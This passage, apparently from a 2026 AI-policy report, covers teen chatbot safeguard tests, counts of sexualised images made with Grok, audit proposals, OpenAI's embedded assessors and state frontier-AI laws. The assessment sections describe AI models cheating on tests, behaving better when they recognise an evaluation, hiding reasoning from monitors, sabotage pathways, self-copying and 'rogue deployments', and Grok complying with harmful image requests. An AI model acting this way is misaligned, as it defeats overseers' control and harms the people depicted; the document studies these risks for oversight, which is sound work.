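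Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, and the teen version mostly stopped ending its replies with follow-up questions, a habit Common Sense Media had criticised the year before. But it still used other phrases that invited users to keep talking, even in a crisis. The testers also found that some protections had worsened since the launch, and they gave ChatGPT failing scores on three of the five severe harms they treat as red lines. Chatterjee (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, reported that the chatbot still talked to teenagers like a friend, although OpenAI had promised less of this.

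The results for parental alerts are the most worrying. OpenAI had advertised that it would notify parents about dangerous conversations, but no alert arrived when the testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. If each account independently had a 25% chance of producing an alert that reached the parent, the chance of getting none from 13 accounts would be 0.75¹³, or about 2%. Either alerts are rare in such cases, or something about these accounts prevented them.

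OpenAI disputed the findings and said that the testing didn't reflect how its teen safeguards work. The objection could be partly right, for example if the company's system needs more of an account's history before it alerts a parent. But a real teenager may open a new account and describe a crisis on the first day, and a parent who relies on the advertised alerts would expect to receive one then. OpenAI could largely settle the dispute by publishing what triggers an alert and how often it sends them.

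The Youth AI Safety Institute asked OpenAI to stop marketing the product and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until OpenAI can offer them a safe version. The institute worries that the teen version could give parents false confidence. This is a particular risk with safeguards that people can't see working, because a parent who receives no alerts can't tell whether their child is fine or the alerts have failed.

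## The count of sexualised images made with Grok

CCDH's researchers wrote the prompts for its chatbot tests themselves. In January 2026, CCDH could instead study what real users had asked for and received. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, which xAI owned. Anyone on X could reply to another person's photograph, ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and get the edited picture as a public post. Outsiders could therefore collect these posts and count the harmful ones.

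Such requests became more common through December 2025 and surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

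### Three samples from one account

On 5 January, the European non-profit AI Forensics published the first large analysis, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). It used Google's Gemini model to judge whether each image showed a person, how old the person looked, and whether they wore "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 images gave the same proportions for attire and gender.

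The other two analyses came out on 22 January. The New York Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH drew a random sample and classified it with an AI tool. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH counted photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations; people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing; and images showing sexual fluids.

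| | Bouchaud (AI Forensics) | Conger and colleagues (New York Times) | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| Period | 25 December–1 January | 1–7 January | 29 December–8 January |
| What counted | People in minimal attire | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |
| Share of images | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

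The three shares are more consistent than they look. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire were women, so about 43% of all the images (0.53 × 0.81) showed women dressed that way, close to the New York Times's figure. If the same proportion holds for CCDH's sample, about half of the 24-point gap between CCDH's figure and the newspaper's exists because CCDH also counted men. CCDH's broad definition may explain much of the rest.

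Bouchaud did not estimate a total and warned against generalising beyond the images collected. The manual check covered 100 images, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on the 53%. Only about two of those images would have shown an apparent minor, so the check hardly tested how well Gemini recognised age.

### From 20,000 images to three million

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) describes its total as an estimate "based on our sampling". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the numbers behind it:

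12,995 sexualised images / 20,000 sampled images = 0.64975

0.64975 × 4.6 million images ≈ 2.99 million

CCDH's published total is 3,002,712, which implies it used an unrounded base of about 4.62 million images. Each image in the sample therefore represents about 231 on X. The sample included 101 sexualised images of people CCDH judged likely to be children, which gives an estimate of 23,338 such images on X. Over 11 days, the two totals average 190 sexualised images a minute and one of a child every 41 seconds.

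Chance has little effect on the larger estimate. The 95% margin of error on the 65% is 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, which is roughly 30,000 images. The estimate for children is much less precise because it comes from only 101 cases. The margin of error there is about 1.96 × √101, or 20 cases, so the total could be from about 19,000 to 28,000.

These margins assume that CCDH classified every image correctly. The sample contained almost 12,900 sexualised images of adults. If the AI tool misclassified four in every thousand of these as images of children, it would have added about 52 false cases, roughly half of the 101 counted, unless someone removed them afterwards. The tool could also have classified teenagers as adults, which would make the estimate too low.

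Bouchaud's sample shows how uncertain the number of images of children is. About 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, and a manual search of these found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire. If images like these 30 were equally common among CCDH's 4.62 million, there would be about 6,900, less than a third of CCDH's estimate. Bouchaud's collection ended on 1 January and wasn't a random sample, so this isn't a rival estimate, but the difference is too large to be chance alone. The two groups also used different definitions, and users may have targeted children more often in the week after Bouchaud's collection ended.

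### Sexualised, non-consensual and illegal images

CCDH didn't examine the prompts, so its count of three million sexualised images may include pictures of invented people and those that users requested of themselves. Musk's bikini picture also meets CCDH's definition. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reports a much lower figure from the AI detection company Copyleaks, which found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. According to Indicator, Copyleaks called this figure conservative, and the figure covers only posts the company had observed.

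Other evidence suggests that many people had not consented. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, and 95% of them were replies. In almost all of these, the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. But many of the posts asked for something other than an image, so they don't give a rate of non-consensual editing.

People sometimes lose these distinctions when they repeat the figures. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But CCDH's figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and its definition can cover a picture of a child in swimwear that does not meet the legal definition of such material. AI Forensics argues in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that many legal definitions are too narrow, because a bikini picture made without consent,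 or a picture altered to remove a Muslim woman's hijab, can also do serious harm.

### The safeguards that failed

Users could make sexualised images with Grok without a jailbreak. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused to generate nude images but complied with requests to put people in revealing clothes. Fortune (2026) reported on 6 January that the request "put her in a transparent bikini" still worked. Bouchaud found that Grok also followed prompts as blunt as a request to replace a Nazi flag with an ISIS flag, which suggests that its input filtering was generally weak.

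X had a safeguard against known abuse images, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of pictures that others have already reported. It can't recognise a picture that Grok has just created, so X needed to stop new abuse images as Grok generated them.

The companies also seem to have prepared badly. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. EU law requires X to assess the large-scale risks of its service, but none of its three annual reports assessed Grok. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". xAI's safety framework also helped little, because its threshold for severe harm is far too high to cover such images.

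### What X changed, and what still worked

X first limited image generation by the Grok account to paying users, on 8 or 9 January depending on the source. AI Forensics found that verified users then made virtually all of the images, up from 22% before the change. About a week later, X said it would no longer let anyone use the account to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

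The proportion of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. This is good evidence that something worked on X, but it may not have been the second restriction, because X only announced that on 14 or 15 January. A paywall would reduce the number of images but wouldn't by itself change what they showed. X may have started filtering before the announcement, or paying users may have made different requests.

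The improvement had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that the account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. X was also slow to remove old images. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January, and that images stayed available at their direct addresses even after the posts were deleted.

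Later checks still found sexualised images. In June, WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website, and the companies removed them soon afterwards, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. InternetUA's *ШІ Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) adds that users had learned to get round the restrictions with veiled descriptions, and that Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new limits worked. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the subjects hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

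These checks show that the safeguards could still fail, but not how often. None of them repeated CCDH's random sample, and outsiders can't draw one from images that people generate privately.

### The companies' reply

X and xAI did not respond to the New York Times's requests for comment. In public statements in January, they promised action against illegal content but did not dispute the estimates. X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. It had sued CCDH in 2023 over an earlier study. X could have published a more accurate count from its own records.

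Robins-Early (2026) reports in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos* that Musk denied knowing of "any naked underage images". Even if true, his denial doesn't contradict CCDH's estimate, which includes images of children in swimwear and underwear.

Musk also said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports that xAI sued a user in July. Punishing users may deter some abuse, but it doesn't explain why Grok complied with such simple requests.

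### Investigations and lawsuits

Most of the official response in January came before CCDH published its estimate:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 January | French authorities open an investigation after lawmakers raise the issue |
| 5 January | AI Forensics publishes its analysis; Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacts X |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of the year |
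| 8–9 January | X limits image generation to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| 14 January | California's Attorney General opens an investigation |
| 14–15 January | X announces its block on editing real people into revealing clothing |
| 22 January | CCDH and the New York Times publish their estimates |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |

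In an open letter, 28 women's groups and other organisations called on Apple and Google to act over the apps. Neither company had removed Grok from its store by 22 January. AI Forensics asked the European Commission to hold AI developers and platforms jointly responsible when a platform embeds a model. It also wanted the EU's AI Office to investigate whether xAI had kept its commitments under the Code of Practice.

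In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that British law allowed it to investigate how X handled illegal images but not the creation of such images by the standalone Grok service. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI.

By October, Ofcom had narrowed its case to illegal content and the handling of reports and complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that X had fixed a flaw in its age checks for pornography, but this was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding against X. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

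The European Commission's investigation was also still open on 3 December. A new EU ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material had taken effect the day before. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems designed for this purpose and those where such outputs are reasonably foreseeable and reproducible because effective safeguards are missing. Outside testers could help enforce the second part by showing that a simple request repeatedly produces a banned image. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the existing ones.

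In the United States, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that the states allege the company gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users and misled the public about its safety. SpaceX responded with a long statement on protecting children. Victims have also sued, including three teenagers in Tennessee. In May, SpaceX told prospective investors that it had set aside $530 million for possible costs from legal claims, some of them related to Grok, according to InternetUA.

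### What the counts added

CCDH's estimate can't have caused X's two January restrictions or the British and Californian investigations, because all of these came before it was published. The Commission opened its investigation four days after CCDH published, but it had ordered X to preserve evidence two weeks earlier. AI Forensics published early enough to have had some influence, though French lawmakers had already acted and victims were complaining publicly. When Ofcom (2026) opened its case, it cited "deeply concerning reports" without naming either group. But in May, when it announced commitments from X on hate and terrorist content, Ofcom (2026) named CCDH among the organisations whose evidence it had reviewed.

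The counts established the scale of the problem. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from about 8,500 accounts, too many to be a handful of determined users, and roughly half showed people in minimal attire. AI Forensics' second measurement also let outsiders judge X's fix without relying on the company's word. Ofcom went on to collect its own evidence. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom planned an audit of X and Grok for February and March, using accounts and devices under its control.

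## Proposals for independent audits and OpenAI's first embedded assessors

A researcher can count the harmful images on a public account or compare versions of a safety framework, but neither method can confirm that a promised safeguard exists and works inside the company. For example, outsiders only know that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped in the Hugging Face breach because the company told them afterwards.

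Someone independent therefore has to examine evidence that the company keeps private. In January 2026, a large group of researchers set out how auditors could do this. In November, OpenAI agreed to let people from four outside organisations work inside the company as "embedded assessors". They will see more than outside testers have usually seen, but much less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

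### The January 2026 auditing proposal

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that independent inspectors check company accounts, food and consumer products more rigorously than anyone checks AI. They argue that publishing more information can't close this gap by itself, because companies have good reasons to keep some details secret and only experts can interpret many of the others. An auditor would read the confidential material and publish a conclusion that other people can rely on.

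Auditors would verify a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. If a company says it tests every model for two days before release, for example, an auditor might confirm this and still conclude that two days is too short.

The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and wider social effects such as addiction to chatbots. It would also cover the whole company, because a model could pass every test and still cause a disaster if a thief copied its weights or executives overruled staff who wanted to delay its release. Auditors would therefore need access to the model's internal workings, details of its training, governance records, and records of how the company allocates its computing power, which might reveal a large undisclosed project. They would also interview staff.

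To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. If even that is too risky, Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise the material, although the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

How much an audit proves depends on how much the auditors take on trust. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

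- AAL-1: auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can speak mainly about one system. This is the best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI.
- AAL-2: auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company more broadly. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3: auditors take still less for granted. Nobody can yet carry out such an audit.
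- AAL-4: auditors can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important. This isn't feasible yet either.

A company might claim, for example, that it monitors all internal use of its models. At AAL-1, auditors might read a description of the system and question the team that runs it. At AAL-2, they might choose their own sample of internal activity and look for the matching records. At AAL-4, they would need to be able to detect records that the company had forged.

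Audit results would also expire. Each conclusion would state the conditions under which it holds, and it would lapse automatically if one of them stopped being met, for example because the company changed the model. This would avoid the outdated grades that affected the AI Safety Index.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties. They also want standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for the most accommodating auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They are less definite about who should pay. The audited company usually pays in financial auditing, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

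They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, which could withdraw accreditation from careless auditors. To encourage companies to take part, they want governments to include audit requirements when buying AI systems, and they expect audits to make AI risks easier to insure.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an audit needs a meaningful standard to check the company against. Under SB 53, for example, a company that had promised very little could still pass an audit of whether it kept its promises. Comparing the company with best practice would help, but the company and its auditors might disagree about what that is. The proposal also deals mainly with models whose weights stay private, so only part of it would apply to a company like Mistral.

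Six of the proposal's authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI later admitted. Such organisations would gain work and influence from a system of audits. They also know from direct experience what outsiders can't see under the current arrangements.

### An earlier review of an Anthropic risk report

METR has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, starting with a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (METR, 2025). In spring 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic had considered eight ways the model might do this, such as planting hidden flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models or copying itself outside the company.

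According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The two sides discussed the evidence in a shared Slack channel and in comments on the document. METR had a draft after two weeks.

Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR agreed that publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, although it thought the company could release part of one passage. Reviewing redactions is one of the most useful things an outside reviewer can do, because someone who has read the missing text can tell the public whether it affects the conclusion.

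METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but disagreed with much of the reasoning. Anthropic's tests for misalignment relied heavily on artificial scenarios, and a model that recognises a test may behave better. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment hadn't caught. In its own tests, METR found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with five for the previous model, though it hadn't checked the two in the same way. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

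The other main dispute was about the model's abilities. Anthropic again relied mainly on its small staff survey, which METR didn't expect to detect worrying new abilities reliably. METR admitted it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers wouldn't have that reassurance about a model that a company uses only internally.

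Anthropic's private answers both reduced and increased METR's doubts. For example, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried that other experiments had unnoticed flaws. Anthropic also revised its report in response to the review, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones.

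METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto this review too. The only redaction was minor: METR reworded one point to reveal less about the model's training. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never appeared. METR still wants companies to give up the veto and keep only a right to request redactions.

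A review of this kind also starts from the company's own argument. METR could criticise the eight pathways and suggest missing assumptions, but it didn't build a separate case from raw evidence inside Anthropic. Embedded assessors could, in principle, do more to build their own case from such evidence.

### The four organisations and their tasks

OpenAI's earlier arrangements with outside testers restricted what the testers could disclose. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviewed and approved what they published. In one of the contract excerpts it released, even the terms of the agreement were confidential, so a tester bound by that clause couldn't freely explain how the contract had limited its work.

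In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman then did the same. OpenAI later published principles for outside assessment. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted outsiders to examine its safety cases, including whether the evidence holds up and whether staff had followed the conditions, and to test whether its safeguards withstand jailbreaks.

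OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the four assessors on 16 November.

| Organisation | Legal form | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Apparently a British limited company | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | For-profit company | Study the internal workings of models to monitor and correct their training |
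| METR | Non-profit | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Non-profit, with charitable status under US tax law | Judge whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect problems such as deception |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. The team will look for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developers' control over itself or its successors. It will examine four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

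The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose a monitor detects 70% of attempts. It would miss a single attempt 30% of the time but would miss all three of three independent attempts only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so a clean record would be fairly good evidence against repeated subversion. But a model that had learned to conceal its reasoning might evade the monitor every time, in which case a clean record would be very weak evidence. The assessors also need to know which models the monitor covered, because its record applies only to those models.

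METR will examine a single training run but can decide what to look for. It will have access to saved versions of the model from different stages, records of what the model did, and records from OpenAI's monitoring. These could reveal bad behaviour that the model showed early in training and later learned to hide. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of the company's monitoring. METR found several new vulnerabilities in that monitoring during an earlier pilot exercise, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

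Transluce will assess OpenAI's alignment tests themselves. A good score on these tests is no reason to trust a model if they can't detect deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing selected alignment tests, transcripts of earlier runs and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. They will also try some of their own tests on a few models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released.

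Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, although it also plans to publish what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares this to contract work for OpenAI and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is hard to count that work as an independent check on the company.

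### What the assessors may see, ask and publish

OpenAI agreed on a separate scope with each organisation. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. This improves on a contract with secret terms, because a refusal now does some harm to OpenAI's reputation.

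The assessors work on site in a secure environment. OpenAI supplies Transluce's staff with computers and office space, so they can see material that the company wouldn't allow out of the building. Each member of the Transluce team also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will see valuable secrets, but a company could use the same power to keep out a persistent critic.

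If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its OpenAI contact. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and if that fails, it can go to the committee directly. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but the critical scorecard *OpenAI Report Card* notes that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company. The committee can review a dispute from outside management, but most of the directors who could serve on it also have a duty to OpenAI's business.

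Although the assessors are embedded, OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a problem discreetly would therefore be unlikely to go to them. Employees may already be cautious because OpenAI dismissed staff in October. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that those firings exposed the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves.

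Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' mistakes. But some important facts, such as whether managers put pressure on a safety team, may exist only in people's memories. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

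OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, both of which Brundage and colleagues had recommended. A cooling-off period discourages assessors from being lenient in the hope of getting a job at OpenAI soon afterwards. These rules work less well when the conflict involves an assessor's whole organisation, which may want a larger contract or, in Goodfire's case, may have been a possible acquisition.

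Each assessor that publishes a report will have to deal with redactions. Apollo plans two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from them, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Under OpenAI's September principles, developers would also get time to fix a problem before assessors publish it. This delay makes sense for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit before it is fixed, but less sense for a finding that the company broke its own rules, since waiting wouldn't protect anyone outside the company.

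The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders can already test released models to some extent, so an embedded assessor could tell the public the most about internal ones. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which may be able to act on them, but the public would have to trust the committee to do so.

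### The promise of employee-level access

Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said interviews help assessors find their blind spots.

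Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concluded that the pilot didn't meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a different promise, made under an agreement called the White House Accord, and didn't mention the one from September. He reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

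Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, replied that the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. It added that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

These answers explain why OpenAI might start small, but they don't show that it kept the promise. An ordinary employee doesn't have to notify the company before a substantive conversation with a colleague. Embedded assessment is new, as OpenAI says, but assessors already had some guidance. Transluce will report its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and Brundage and colleagues had published their recommendations ten months earlier.

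The pilot also gives Apollo less access than it had called for. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September that outsiders need "employee-equivalent access", because some of the worst risks arise during internal use and depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. The word "towards" in the title of Apollo's November announcement suggests that it sees the pilot as a step towards such access. Apollo could reasonably have refused these terms, but it would then have learned nothing about OpenAI's training, and OpenAI might have found a less demanding assessor.

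The table compares the pilot with the auditing proposal.

| | Brundage and colleagues' proposal | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects | Mainly unintended behaviour, during training and internal use |
| View of the company | Models, hardware and governance together | Separate projects on models, tests and monitoring |
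| Choice of methods | Auditors set their own criteria and can change the scope | Assessors have some freedom within an agreed scope, and OpenAI decides on further access |
| Payment | Urgent search for alternatives to payment by the audited company | Transluce accepts no fee, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Full findings | Go to the board and executives, and sometimes to regulators | Transluce's go to a committee of the Foundation's board |

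The pilot probably goes beyond AAL-1 in the depth of its access, but it doesn't reach AAL-2, which requires a broader look at the company. None of the four organisations has as its main task assessing the security of the model weights, how executives decide on a release, or the isolated environments that OpenAI uses during research. Favourable reports could therefore leave out some of the most important safeguards, and readers should be careful not to treat them as a verdict on OpenAI as a whole.

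### Access and dependence

Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risks from AI agents inside the companies. They shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning and private information about monitoring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't yet have made one hard to shut down.

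None of the companies had a right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could redact its own non-public information and could leave the project silently before approving any of that information for publication. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. If companies are more likely to leave after a bad result, the published findings will look better than the full set would have.

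METR also admitted that its need for good relationships with companies influenced its judgement. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that it hid a serious danger. But readers can't learn from METR which of the four companies monitors its agents best. The Future of Life Institute does rank companies, but it has to rely largely on what they publish.

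Assessors can depend on developers for access as well as money. Brundage and colleagues' rules on payment and financial disclosure would help when an assessor depends on fees, but Transluce accepts no fee and still needs OpenAI's consent to return. OpenAI can find another assessor or manage without one, whereas an organisation that specialises in inside access has few alternatives if the main developers stop inviting it.

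Even so, access has given assessors evidence that no outsider could have gathered. METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate how close the company was to its own threshold for automated research, and it found flaws in both companies' monitoring. The Midas Project can criticise OpenAI without asking permission, but it couldn't inspect the safeguards, so it had to argue about the wording of a framework. For most questions about internal safeguards, a somewhat dependent assessor with good evidence is more useful than a fully independent one with none, provided the dependent assessor can say what it was refused.

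That condition makes the right to describe the limits of the work especially valuable. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. OpenAI's assessors can report a problem, publish most of what they find and appeal to a board committee, but they cannot stop a training run. Some bills would legally require developers to admit auditors, so assessors would at least not need to stay on good terms with a company to gain access.

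OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details. Transluce's account of the requests OpenAI declined will give legislators and other assessors a list of what to ask for.

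## From recommendations to legislation

Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier AI that turns some of the critics' recommendations into legal duties. All three laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Only Illinois requires an independent audit, and no state sets a level of danger at which a company must hold back a model.

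### California's two bills

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill much stricter than the state's current law. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and cost more than $100 million. It would have required developers to be able to shut down such a model completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

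In California, a bill's sponsors are outside organisations that help to draft and promote it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

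Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) quotes his complaint that the bill would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems. Newsom also warned that small models could be "equally or even more dangerous". In effect, he argued that the bill covered both too much and too little because it used a model's size to measure its danger.

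A working group of experts then wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which sets out principles for legislators without endorsing or rejecting any particular bill. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began as a short measure on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, but after the report came out he added the duties to publish a framework and report incidents. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, along with the Secure AI Project, and Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI lobbied against it, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

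Wiener and the sponsors had given up every provision that could have stopped a release. An intermediate version of SB 53 still required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. The deadline for reporting most incidents grew from 72 hours to 15 days. Under SB 1047, a violation that led to serious harm could have cost a developer 10% of what it had spent on computing power to train the model, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million. SB 53 lowered the maximum fine to $1 million.

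Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a wider shift in state bills from liability to transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. SB 53 looks weak beside SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, but the sponsors' realistic alternative was probably no law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the bill banned releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the amended act follows the same basic template as SB 53. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents,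 which is shorter than SB 53's.

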